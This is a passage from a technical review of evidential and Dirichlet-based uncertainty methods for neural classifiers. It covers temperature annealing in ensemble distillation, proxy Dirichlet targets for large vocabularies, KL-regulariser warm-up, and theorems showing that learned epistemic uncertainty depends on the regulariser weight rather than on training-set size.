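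The student did not preserve the ensemble's split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. On YouTube comments, average epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.08 nats in the ensemble to 0.03 in the student, while average aleatoric uncertainty rose from 0.17 to 0.57. The added 1 probably contributed, because it limits a two-class student's mutual information to 0.193 nats, the value for a flat Dirichlet, whereas an ensemble's can reach 0.693.

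Good calibration doesn't require a meaningful S either. In another experiment with the Laplace teacher, fixing S at five times the number of classes for every text lowered the calibration error on SST2 from 1.9% to 0.3% and on YouTube comments from 2.1% to 1.8%, though it raised the error on the other two tasks. When S is the same for every text, the student's output can give almost no indication that one text is less familiar than another.

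## Annealing the temperature and the regulariser during training

Dirichlet students and label-trained evidential networks can both fail early in training. The usual remedy is called annealing in both cases, but the two methods are otherwise quite different. For students that copy an ensemble, temperature annealing softens the outputs of teacher and student at first, then gradually lowers the temperature to 1, so the final loss is unchanged. For networks trained on class labels, regulariser warm-up raises the weight λ of the KL penalty from near zero. The penalty stays in the loss after the warm-up, and its final weight helps determine how much evidence the network is trained to produce.

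Temperature scaling is separate from annealing the temperature or the regulariser, and happens after training. It divides all the logits of a trained network by one number T, chosen on held-out data to improve calibration. The predicted class stays the same, but in a Dirichlet network with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ the total concentration S changes along with the probabilities. With T = 2, concentration parameters of (100, 10, 1) become about (10, 3.2, 1), so S falls from 111 to about 14 and the top class's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.71.

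### Softening the teacher and the student

Malinin and colleagues introduced temperature annealing because the likelihood loss is hard to minimise when the student's initial Dirichlet overlaps little with the teacher ensemble's predictions. Ensemble members are usually almost certain about the images they trained on, so their predictions lie near the corners of the simplex. An untrained student outputs a Dirichlet with most of its density near the centre.

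Their solution divides the logits of both by a temperature T:

$$p_k^{(m)} = \frac{e^{z_k^{(m)}/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j^{(m)}/T}}, \qquad \alpha_k = e^{z_k/T}$$

Here $z^{(m)}$ are the logits of ensemble member m and $z$ those of the student. A high temperature moves the members' predictions towards the centre, where the student already has density. Malinin and colleagues store the members' logits instead of their probabilities so that they can change T during training.

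They tie the temperature to the learning rate, which rises and then falls over a cycle of c epochs, or passes through the training data:

$$T(t) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } t \le c/2 \\ 10 - 9\,\dfrac{t - c/2}{c/2} & \text{if } c/2 < t \le c \\ 1 & \text{if } t > c \end{cases}$$

On CIFAR-10 the cycle took 60 of the 90 epochs, so the student spent 30 epochs at T = 10, 30 with a falling temperature and 30 at T = 1. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet the three phases lasted 75, 75 and 50 epochs.

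The cooler phases matter because a high temperature shrinks the disagreement that the student is supposed to learn. Suppose two members output the logits (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0). At T = 1, each member gives a different class a probability of 0.96, and their disagreement is 0.59 nats. At T = 10, both predictions are close to uniform, and the disagreement is only 0.014 nats. A student trained only at T = 10 would learn that these members almost agree.

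Malinin and colleagues report that heating was necessary on all three image datasets. When they tried initial temperatures of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, distillation succeeded only at 5 and above. They chose 10 as the best of 5, 10 and 20, although the gains over 5 were not significant. They did not test other schedules extensively, so the results support heating in general more than this particular schedule. Annealing made ordinary students less accurate, and they used a fixed temperature of 2.5 for those students instead.

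### The gradient at the start of training

The gradient of the likelihood loss shows what heating changes. Ryabinin and colleagues give it for T = 1. With a temperature it becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\alpha_k}{T}\Big[\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(S) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p_k^{(m)}\Big]$$

Suppose a three-class student outputs (1, 1, 1) and the teacher's logits are (10, 0, 0). The student's part of the bracket is ψ(1) − ψ(3) = −1.5 for every class. At T = 1 the teacher's log-probabilities are almost exactly 0 for class 1 and −10 for the other two, so the bracket is −1.5 for class 1 and −1.5 + 10 = 8.5 for each of the others. The table shows how the bracket changes with temperature.

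| Temperature | Teacher's probability for class 1 | Bracket for class 1 | Bracket for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | −1.50 | +8.50 |
| 2 | 0.987 | −1.49 | +3.51 |
| 5 | 0.787 | −1.26 | +0.74 |
| 10 | 0.576 | −0.95 | +0.05 |

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient. At T = 1 the first update mostly lowers the logits of the two wrong classes, each by almost six times as much as it raises the logit of class 1, so its main effect is to reduce S. At T = 10 the update raises the logit of class 1 and barely changes the other two. The factor 1/T makes all the updates smaller but doesn't change their relative sizes.

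The imbalance comes from the logarithm. The teacher gives each wrong class a probability of about 0.00005, which is close to 0 but has a logarithm of about −10. The small uniform component that Malinin and colleagues mix into the predictions only reduces the +8.5 to +7.9. Ordinary distillation compares the probabilities themselves. For the same student and teacher at T = 1, its gradient is −0.67 for class 1 and +0.33 for each other class. This may be why ordinary students don't need annealing.

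With ten classes and the same teacher logits (10 for one class and 0 for the rest), the bracket for each wrong class is +2.23 at T = 2 and −0.03 at T = 5. This fits the finding that students needed an initial temperature of at least 5, though the logit gap of 10 is arbitrary.

### Thousands of classes

On tasks with 1,000 or more classes, Ryabinin and colleagues could not get the likelihood loss to converge. They traced the problem to the tail classes, the many classes to which the ensemble gives almost no probability. In their analysis, the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 equally among the others. For a student that starts at the flat Dirichlet, the gradients at T = 1 are as follows:

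| Number of classes | Correct class | Each tail class | All tail classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.50 | +8.40 | +17 |
| 10 | −2.83 | +8.58 | +77 |
| 1,000 | −7.48 | +8.63 | +8,624 |
| 40,000 | −11.17 | +8.63 | +345,000 |

As the number of tail classes grows, the gradient for each one hardly changes, so their combined gradient grows. With 1,000 classes, it is more than 1,000 times that of the correct class. In ordinary distillation the two would be equal in size, because the gradients add up to zero. Ryabinin and colleagues conclude that the student remains stuck fitting tiny probabilities that hardly affect its predictions. They found the same imbalance for a student close to convergence and for one that has made a confident mistake.

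No temperature annealing is reported for the runs that failed, so those failures don't show that it can't work with many classes. But the arithmetic isn't encouraging. With 1,000 classes, setting T = 10 changes the bracket from +8.63 to −0.57 for each tail class and from −7.48 to −2.18 for the correct class. The individual values are now reasonable, but those for the 999 tail classes still add up to about −570. The first updates would therefore mainly raise the concentration parameters of all classes together.

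### A proxy for the ensemble

Their solution replaces the members' individual predictions with a single Dirichlet target. Its mean is the ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$, and its total concentration comes from an approximation based on Stirling's formula for the gamma function:

$$\beta_0 = \frac{K - 1}{2\sum_k \bar p_k \big(\ln \bar p_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln p_k^{(m)}\big)}, \qquad \beta_k = \bar p_k\, \beta_0$$

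The sum in the denominator is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's mean to each member, another measure of disagreement, so $\beta_0$ gets smaller as the members disagree more. For the three members that roughly agreed in the previous section, the sum is 0.0178 and $\beta_0$ is 56. The best-fitting Dirichlet had almost the same total concentration, 57. Finding it takes an iterative search, but the proxy needs only one formula.

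The target matters less than the direction of the divergence. Forward KL to the proxy has the same problem with tail classes as the likelihood loss, so Ryabinin and colleagues use reverse KL. They also add 1 to every concentration parameter of both student and target, which keeps the digamma functions out of the range below 1, where they change steeply. After division by $\beta_0$, and apart from a constant, the loss is

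$$L = \sum_k \bar p_k\,\big[\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_k)\big] + \frac{1}{\beta_0}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

This is the belief-matching loss with two changes. The ensemble's average prediction replaces the class label, and $1/\beta_0$ replaces the constant λ that the researcher chose. The ensemble's disagreement determines $\beta_0$ separately for each input. The logarithms of the members' tiny probabilities now affect only $\beta_0$. At the flat Dirichlet with 1,000 classes, the gradient is −1.64 for the correct class and +0.001 for each tail class, so the correct class's gradient is larger in magnitude than the other 999 combined.

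The added 1 distorts the target's mean when members disagree strongly. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, $\beta_0$ is only 1.6, and adding 1 for each of the ten classes increases it by 10. The target's mean probability for "cat" then drops from 0.496 to 0.16. Dirichlet students trained with the proxy therefore still tend to spread probability over classes that every member rules out.

A later experiment suggests that the likelihood has a problem besides being hard to optimise. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) fitted a Dirichlet directly to the outputs of up to 50 networks for each test image. One version matched the ensemble's means and variances, and another started from that fit and improved the likelihood over 20 steps. On CIFAR-100 the likelihood version was more underconfident, and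 its negative log-likelihood on the true labels was consistently worse. No student network had to learn these Dirichlets, so difficult gradients can't explain the difference.

### Results with the proxy target

Ryabinin and colleagues first compared the losses on artificial spirals like those in the 2019 experiments, deliberately leaving out temperature annealing. With three classes, the error rate was 2.0% for the likelihood loss and 1.2% for the proxy target. With ten classes, the rates were 4.9% and 0.6%. With twenty classes, the likelihood loss failed to converge, while the proxy student's error rate was 0.5%. The likelihood student's median S with ten classes was also far too low, at about 12, compared with 2,700 for the proxy student and 8,900 for the ensemble.

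For ImageNet, they distilled ten ResNet-50 networks. The table gives percentages, with AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. The artistic renditions, such as drawings and sculptures, show classes from the training data, while the new classes don't occur in it.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on renditions | Renditions, total uncertainty | Renditions, epistemic score | New classes, total uncertainty | New classes, epistemic score |
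|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75.9 | 4.8 | 21.3 | 83.0 | – | 50.7 | – |
| Ordinary student | 77.0 | 1.6 | 15.8 | 83.9 | – | 48.8 | – |
| Proxy student | 77.1 | 1.6 | 12.1 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 52.1 | 53.2 |
| Ensemble | 79.0 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 86.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 61.2 |

The proxy student trained without trouble and was as accurate as the ordinary student. Its clearest advantage was better calibration on renditions. The epistemic score added little, because it detected renditions less well than total uncertainty did and detected new classes hardly better than guessing. The ensemble's own score was only moderately good at detecting new classes, and the student reproduced little of that ability.

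The evidence for the epistemic score was better in machine translation. A translation model performs a classification each time it chooses the next word fragment from its vocabulary, which here had 40,000 fragments. Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of ten English-to-German models. The proxy student scored 29.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, compared with 28.8 for a single model, 29.4 for an ordinary student and 30.1 for the ensemble. They then tested how well the models' uncertainty separated normal English sentences from unusual inputs.

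| Unusual input | Single model, total uncertainty (AUROC, %) | Proxy student, total uncertainty (%) | Proxy student, epistemic score (%) | Ensemble, epistemic score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English with shuffled word fragments | 80.7 | 78.3 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| Transcripts of English speech | 73.7 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 73.7 |
| German sentences | 32.8 | 38.3 | 70.9 | 82.4 |
| French sentences | 27.1 | 15.9 | 60.1 | 73.6 |

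Total uncertainty did worse than guessing on German and French because the models were usually more certain about sentences in the wrong language. The student's epistemic score did better than guessing, but still much worse than the ensemble's.

The method did worse on speech recognition, with a vocabulary of 5,000. The proxy student got 7.1% of words wrong, compared with 6.1% for a single model and 4.2% for the ensemble of six. Ryabinin and colleagues suspect that the student needed longer training. The CIFAR-100 comparison by Park and colleagues showed that the proxy target doesn't guarantee good results with fewer classes either.

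### Raising the regulariser weight gradually

Networks that learn from class labels have no teacher to soften. Their early difficulty comes from the KL penalty, which pulls the output towards the flat Dirichlet before the network has learned to classify. Sensoy and colleagues therefore set the weight in epoch t to

$$\lambda_t = \min(1,\, t/10)$$

They wanted the network to explore different solutions first, without settling too soon on a uniform output for examples it misclassifies.

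Suppose a network with three classes outputs Dirichlet parameters (5, 2, 1) for an image whose true class is the second. With the full weight λ = 1, the Sensoy loss is 2.27. It would fall to 0.83 if the network output no evidence, (1, 1, 1), and to 0.54 if it output (2, 5, 1). Removing all the evidence would achieve 83% of the improvement from switching to (2, 5, 1), without the network learning anything about the image. With λ = 0.1, the three losses are 1.15, 0.83 and 0.30, and removing the evidence achieves only 38% of the improvement. Most examples are misclassified early in training, so a high weight would push many of them towards zero evidence. With ReLU, they could then get stuck there.

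Researchers still use this kind of schedule. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) raises the penalty's weight linearly over a chosen number of epochs, so that the network fits the labels before the penalty takes full effect. It also multiplies the penalty by a separate constant, so the final weight doesn't have to be 1.

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki use a schedule that depends on the number of classes and rises until the end of training:

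$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_0}{K} \cdot \frac{t}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $T_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of epochs and $\lambda_0$ sets the overall strength. With 100 classes, 30 epochs and $\lambda_0 = 1$, the weight is 0.0033 after ten epochs, when the Sensoy schedule has reached 1. The weight reaches its final value of 0.01 only in the last epoch, so the network has little time to adjust to it.

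Research code for uncertainty methods doesn't always document such choices, as Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) note in their paper on *probly*, a Python package for uncertainty estimation. When the regulariser's final weight isn't documented, evidence values from different networks are hard to compare, because that weight affects them.

### A collapse that looked well calibrated

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also show that training can fail badly without a gradual schedule. They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 from random starting weights, with the same architecture, evidence function and loss. The loss was the squared error plus a KL penalty on the whole Dirichlet, including the true class, which the Sensoy penalty leaves out. With a linear annealing schedule, accuracy rose steadily and S did not grow excessively. Without annealing, accuracy fell to 1%, the same as random guessing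 among 100 classes, and the average S grew to about ten million.

The calibration error did not reveal the collapse, since it was lower for the collapsed network (about 0.25%) than for the successful one (about 7.5%). The collapsed network gave every class a probability of about 1% and was right about 1% of the time, so its confidence almost matched its accuracy. Vacuity would also be misleading, because with 100 classes and S at ten million it is 0.00001, which normally indicates near-certainty. The Dirichlet's variance is tiny and almost the same for every image, so a system can't use it to decide when to abstain. Plotting accuracy and S during training would reveal the problem immediately.

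The cause is less clear. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki write that training lowers the loss by raising the evidence for all classes equally, but they don't isolate the term responsible. Their formulas suggest that it isn't the KL penalty. When all 100 classes have equal probability, the error part of the loss is 0.99 whatever the value of S. Raising S from 100 to ten million removes the variance part, which lowers the loss by less than 0.01, but it increases the KL divergence from 0 to about 530. With the KL penalty at full weight, the collapsed state therefore has a much higher loss than outputting no evidence. Large, unstable updates early in training could still have caused the collapse, but the experiment doesn't test this.

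The variance part doesn't seem to explain the collapse on its own either. In a separate experiment, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki fine-tuned networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet. One version used the squared error, including its variance part, without any KL penalty. On CIFAR-100 it was about as accurate as most of the versions with an annealed penalty. The collapse is therefore a good reason to be careful when training from scratch with many classes, but it doesn't show that every evidential network needs a warm-up.

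## Why the learned uncertainty does not shrink as data grow

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate, so in a Dirichlet network S should rise at familiar inputs as the training set grows. Shen and colleagues proved that the usual losses don't produce this behaviour. At a familiar input, the output that minimises these losses depends on the true class probabilities and the regulariser weight λ, but not on the number of training examples.

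### The output that minimises the loss

The result is easiest to derive for belief matching. Take an input whose true class probabilities are $\eta = (\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K)$, and let q be the Dirichlet that the network outputs for it. If the label is class k, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p_k] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

With unlimited data, class k is the label in a share $\eta_k$ of cases, so the average loss is

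$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[-\sum_k \eta_k \ln p_k\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln q(p)$ minus the logarithm of the flat density, which is a constant. Dividing the average loss by λ therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln q(p) - \sum_k \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda} \ln p_k\Big] + \text{constant}$$

The sum is the logarithm of $\prod_k p_k^{\eta_k/\lambda}$. Apart from a constant factor, this product is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters $1 + \eta_k/\lambda$. The whole expression is therefore

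$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1 + \eta/\lambda)\big) + \text{constant}$$

It is smallest when q is exactly that Dirichlet, so the best output is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

With ten classes and λ = 0.01, S is 110 and the vacuity is about 0.09. With λ = 0.1, S is 20 and the vacuity is 0.5. These values are the same whether there are a thousand training images or a billion. They are also the same for clear and ambiguous images, because η affects only how the evidence divides among the classes. If the training schedule includes a warm-up, the final λ determines these values.

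The theorem assumes unlimited data, a network that can output any Dirichlet at any input, and training that finds the global minimum. Carlotti and colleagues proved a similar result for finite training sets. If a network is flexible enough to reach belief matching's optimum on every training example, the vacuity at those inputs is again $K/(K + 1/\lambda)$, however large the training set is.

### Why extra labels don't narrow the Dirichlet

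Bayes' rule also combines a flat prior with labels, but it narrows the Dirichlet as labels accumulate because it counts the prior only once. Suppose the same input occurs N times in the training set. The Bayesian posterior minimises the sum of N expected cross-entropies plus one KL divergence from the prior. An evidential loss adds λ times that KL divergence for every label, so the prior's total weight is λN and grows as fast as the data.

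The table compares the two for an input with two possible classes, when 70% of its labels are class 1 and λ = 0.01.

| Number of labels | Bayes' rule | Vacuity | Evidential loss | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (8, 4) | 0.167 | (71, 31) | 0.020 |
| 100 | (71, 31) | 0.020 | (71, 31) | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | (701, 301) | 0.002 | (71, 31) | 0.020 |

The evidential output is right only when there happen to be 1/λ labels. It is overconfident with fewer and too cautious with more.

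Setting λ to 1/N would fix this example, but a real classifier has no single N, because most inputs occur once and the number of similar training examples varies between inputs. Making λ inversely proportional to the training set's size would raise S as the data grow, but equally for an input with thousands of close neighbours and for one with none.

### Measured noise also depends on λ

Aleatoric uncertainty should be a property of the data, so it should be zero for an image that clearly shows a cat. The next table gives the values a ten-class network would produce for such an image if its output were exactly optimal. The last two columns are in nats.

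| λ | Total concentration S | Probability of "cat" | Vacuity | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.49 | 0.190 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 1,010 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 makes a perfectly clear image look very noisy. For an image that could equally well belong to any of the ten classes, the error is smaller and the entropy is underestimated. The true value is 2.30 nats, but the measured value is 2.26 at λ = 0.01 and 2.10 at λ = 0.1. A large λ therefore changes the measured entropy and also narrows the gap between clean and noisy inputs.

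Shen and colleagues tested both consequences. They trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes, drawn from real images and from clusters of points in a plane. They then measured accuracy and average mutual information on held-out data. Accuracy rose with the sample size, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. When they varied λ instead, the measured aleatoric uncertainty changed with it.

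The constant level can also be low. Their default λ was 0.0001, for which the theorem gives a mutual information of only about 0.0004 nats for a clear image with ten possible classes. A user who relies on epistemic uncertainty to detect a small training set would then have the opposite problem, because a network trained on very little data would show the same near-certainty as one trained on a great deal.

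### Which losses the result covers

The formula holds exactly for three families of methods that their inventors justified in different ways. On familiar inputs, the reverse-KL loss of Prior Networks is equivalent to belief matching with λ = 1/β. The Posterior Network's loss subtracts λ times the differential entropy of the output, while belief matching adds λ times the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. That divergence equals minus the differential entropy minus $\ln (K-1)!$, so the two losses differ only by a constant.

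The Posterior Network can have the same problem, even though its evidence includes the number of training examples as a factor. This number multiplies a density that comes from an encoder and flows trained on the same loss. If the training set doubles, training can lower the loss by spreading the features out until the densities halve, which leaves the evidence unchanged. Batch normalisation limits how far the features can spread, so the densities may not fall that far, but the loss still has the same minimum.

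The forward-KL Prior Network instead has a mixture of sharp Dirichlets as its target, which does not depend on sample size either.

For the squared error with a KL term on the whole Dirichlet, the same derivation works up to the last step. Averaging the squared error over the labels leaves the squared distance between p and η, plus a constant. The target density is therefore proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\|p - \eta\|^2}{\lambda}\Big)$$

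on the simplex. This is a bell-shaped bump around η, cut off at the edges of the simplex, and its width depends on λ. It isn't a Dirichlet, so the network can only output the Dirichlet closest to it, for which there is no simple formula.

To check how much the form of the loss matters, Shen and colleagues trained the networks with a much cruder one, the squared error between $\ln \alpha_k$ and a target of $\ln(1 + 1/\lambda)$ for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The uncertainty maps on the clusters of points and the detection scores on real images were similar to those of the original losses. Shen and colleagues suggest reading $S$ as a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs, close to the "energy" of an ordinary classifier (minus the logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits). The Dirichlet would then be mainly a convenient way to train that score.

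### The Sensoy method's masked penalty

Shen and colleagues list the Sensoy method among those their theorem covers, but they write its KL term for the whole Dirichlet. The original term leaves out the true class's evidence, so the penalty depends on the label, and the loss terms don't combine into a divergence between the output and one fixed target. The closed-form result and its squared-error version therefore don't apply to the original loss.

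The conclusion about sample size still does, for a simpler reason. Any loss that adds up a function of the output and the label over the training examples has an average of the form

$$\sum_k \eta_k\, L(\alpha, k)$$

at a given input. This contains η and whatever constants the researcher chose, but not the number of examples, so the minimising output can't depend on that number. The argument covers the masked penalty and the plug-in losses too, as long as λ doesn't change with the size of the training set.

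The original Sensoy loss is arguably worse. With two classes and the final weight λ = 1 that Sensoy and colleagues used, if every label at an input is class 1, the loss keeps falling as the evidence for class 1 grows, and the vacuity approaches 0. If 10% of the labels are class 2, the loss is lowest at Dirichlet parameters of about (5.4, 1), where the vacuity is 0.31. If the labels are split equally, it is lowest at about (1.12, 1.12), where the vacuity is 0.89. Vacuity is supposed to show a lack of evidence, but here it measures how noisy the labels are, so even a million labels at an ambiguous input would not reduce it.

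### What labels can and can't teach

Shen and colleagues were building on earlier criticism by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. They argue that each label is a draw from the class probabilities at its input, so a network can learn those probabilities from enough labels. To learn a Dirichlet in the same way, the network would need several draws from it, each a whole probability vector. Such data can't exist, because the true probability vector at an input is a constant. Training therefore has no correct Dirichlet to approach. The Dirichlet can only represent a reasonable belief about that constant, which depends on a prior.

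Suppose a coin lands heads twice in three tosses. Without a prior, the average expected cross-entropy is 0.833 for Dir(2, 1), 0.654 for Dir(20, 10) and 0.638 for Dir(200, 100), and it approaches 0.637 as the Dirichlet shrinks to the point (2/3, 1/3). The loss is therefore smallest when the network is completely certain of the probability, even though it has seen only three tosses. This follows from Jensen's inequality: for a convex loss, the loss of the average prediction is never larger than the average loss of predictions spread around it.

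Bengs and colleagues then set two requirements for a network with a regulariser. Its epistemic uncertainty should fall steadily as the sample grows, and its Dirichlet should shrink to a single point with unlimited data. They proved in three theorems that loss minimisation can violate both requirements. Uncertainty does not fall steadily without a regulariser or when the regulariser's weight λ is too small, and the Dirichlet does not shrink to a point when λ is too large.

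Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of the theorems about large and small λ. Both proofs take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, but as a density narrows towards a point, its differential entropy falls to −∞. The KL penalty on complete certainty is therefore infinite, so any positive λ, however small, prevents collapse to a point. With the error corrected, the theorem about small λ no longer holds and the theorem about large λ becomes stronger, because the fixed target has a positive width for every λ above 0. The case without a regulariser also follows from the fixed target, which shrinks to a point as λ approaches 0.

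These results left open whether someone might invent a better loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that nobody can. Their comparison is with proper scoring rules, which are losses such as cross-entropy whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. For a network that outputs a distribution Q̂ over probability vectors, they define the expected loss under a belief Q as

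$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[L(\hat Q, y)]\big]$$

and ask whether any loss L makes an honest report, Q̂ = Q, the best one. They conclude that no meaningful loss seems to do so.

The main obstacle is that the expected loss of a report $\hat Q$, $\sum_k \bar p_k L(\hat Q, k)$, depends on the belief Q only through its mean $\bar p$. Two people with beliefs Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(10, 10, 10) both expect each of three labels a third of the time. Every possible report therefore has the same expected loss for both of them, so no loss function can make each person's own belief the single best report.

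Shen and colleagues object that this covers only losses that compare the output with a label drawn from p. Ensemble distribution distillation compares the student's Dirichlet with the full probability vectors of the ensemble's members, which labels don't provide. The student can then learn the Dirichlet's width as well as its mean from a KL divergence to a known target distribution. The objection is convincing for distillation, but it is weaker than Shen and colleagues suggest for networks trained on labels, because belief matching does compare its output with one label at a time. Bengs and colleagues use that form of loss as their classification example.

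### Comparing the width with retrained networks

If no correct Dirichlet exists, it is hard to say how wrong the width of a network's Dirichlet is. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution to compare it against. This is the distribution of predictions for an input x that would result from repeatedly drawing a fresh training set of N examples and training an ordinary classifier on it. It should normally narrow as N grows, because larger samples differ less from each other. An evidential network trained on a single set of N examples should ideally output something close to this distribution.

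The reference distribution depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, so Jürgens and colleagues don't treat it as the one true epistemic uncertainty. Researchers can compute it only with an unlimited supply of new training sets, which in practice means using artificial data.

They proved three results about evidential losses. Losses that use only the Dirichlet's mean, such as the marginal-likelihood loss, don't determine its width, because many Dirichlets have the same mean. Without a regulariser, losses that average over the Dirichlet can reach their minimum at complete certainty. With a regulariser, there is always some λ and some input for which the output differs from the reference distribution. The last result is weak because it doesn't rule out that a well-chosen λ might work. The fixed-target theorem partly rules this out for belief matching, because a single λ can't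 match a reference distribution that changes with N.

Jürgens and colleagues interpret the regulariser as setting a budget. A given λ corresponds to a total epistemic uncertainty over the training examples, and training only distributes this total among them. If the budget is smaller than the total uncertainty of the reference distribution, the network can't match the reference at every input.

Their classification experiment used one input variable x and two classes. The true probability of class 1 was $0.5 + 0.4 \sin 2\pi x$. They drew training inputs only from the range 0 to 0.5, where this probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and tested the networks on the range 0 to 1. The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. To get the reference distribution, they redrew each training set 100 times and retrained a small network with two hidden layers each time. The evidential networks had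 the same architecture apart from an extra output.

Without a regulariser, the loss that averages over the Dirichlet gave very narrow 95% intervals at every sample size, as the theory predicts. With λ = 0.01, the intervals were wider but still very different from the reference, especially where there were no training data. This regularised loss is equivalent to belief matching, so the fixed-target theorem gives its ideal output. Where both classes are equally likely, that output is Dir(51, 51), whose 95% interval is about 0.40 to 0.60 with either 100 or 1,000 examples.

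Jürgens and colleagues measured the distance between each network's output and the reference distribution at 100 points, using six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance was fairly large both where there were training data and where there were none, and changing λ by orders of magnitude made no clear difference. They also trained 40 networks with different starting weights on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 passes. Without a regulariser, the concentration parameters under the averaging loss were still growing when training ended. Under the loss that uses only the mean, they varied widely from run to run, and a regulariser reduced this variation substantially.

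The experiment has only one input variable and uses networks small enough to train on a laptop. But the problem should be easy for a method that measures epistemic uncertainty, and the failures closely match the theorems. Jürgens and colleagues add that many applications only need to rank inputs by uncertainty, which a network can do even when its uncertainty values have no quantitative meaning.

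### Later justifications of the loss

Researchers who work on evidential networks have since defended or reinterpreted the loss. Pandey and colleagues write that the flat prior and the KL term promote high uncertainty near class boundaries and far from the training data by design, to prevent confident errors. They regard the debate about what evidential uncertainty means as separate from their work on training.

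Wanting the model to be cautious is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Near a class boundary with plenty of data, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, and high vacuity mislabels it as a lack of evidence. Caution would be appropriate far from the data, but the KL term can't ensure it because it acts only on training inputs. The fixed-target theorem concerns familiar inputs, where even a cautious person would become more certain with more data. Nothing in the design argument makes the uncertainty depend on sample size.

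*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* gives the loss a more formal basis. It treats each input's class probabilities as unobserved, with a flat Dirichlet prior, and derives a lower bound on the log-probability of the label. Maximising this bound means minimising an expected loss plus a KL term on the whole Dirichlet. The paper uses the squared error as the expected loss and multiplies the KL term by a constant β, which plays the role of λ. This KL term replaces the masked penalty and so stops the true class's evidence from growing without limit. The paper also caps the evidence with a new output layer based on the angle between an input's features and a learned prototype for each class.

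Shen and colleagues' theorem covers the resulting squared-error loss, so its best output does not depend on sample size. With the paper's constants, this output is very uncertain. For a clearly labelled CIFAR-10 image, with β = 0.5, the loss is smallest when the Dirichlet parameters are about (1.35, 1, …, 1), which gives the true class a probability of 0.13 and a vacuity of 0.97. For images of blood cells, with eight classes and β = 0.1, the best vacuity is about 0.58. A network with such outputs can still classify accurately, because the true class only has to rank first, and the paper reports an accuracy of 92.3% on CIFAR-10.

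The paper also proves a generalisation bound, which limits how much higher the loss on new data can be than the loss on the training data. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n training examples. Sample size enters only through this bound, which concerns the loss, not the vacuity. As the bound tightens, minimising the training loss comes closer to minimising the expected loss, but β fixes the output that minimises the expected loss. The proof also assumes that the vacuity never drops below some positive minimum. With ten classes and a minimum of 0.1, the total evidence could never exceed 90, however many examples the network had trained on.

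Carlotti and colleagues show that training with an evidential loss made up of expected cross-entropy and a KL term on the whole Dirichlet is exactly equivalent to approximate Bayesian inference in a particular statistical model. In this model, every training example has its own probability vector, with its own prior and only one label. The likelihood is "tempered", so each label counts as 1/λ observations, or 100 observations when λ = 0.01.

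The learned uncertainty does not shrink as data grow because the model gives each example a separate probability vector. A new example adds a new unknown along with its label and gives no information about the old unknowns. Under exact inference, the prediction for a new input would remain at the prior, however large the training set. Only the network connects the examples, because it computes all their Dirichlets with the same weights. This lets it learn good class probabilities, but λ still determines the amount of evidence. Carlotti and colleagues therefore conclude that the loss teaches the network to classify, while the researcher imposes the uncertainty.

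### Bringing sample size back

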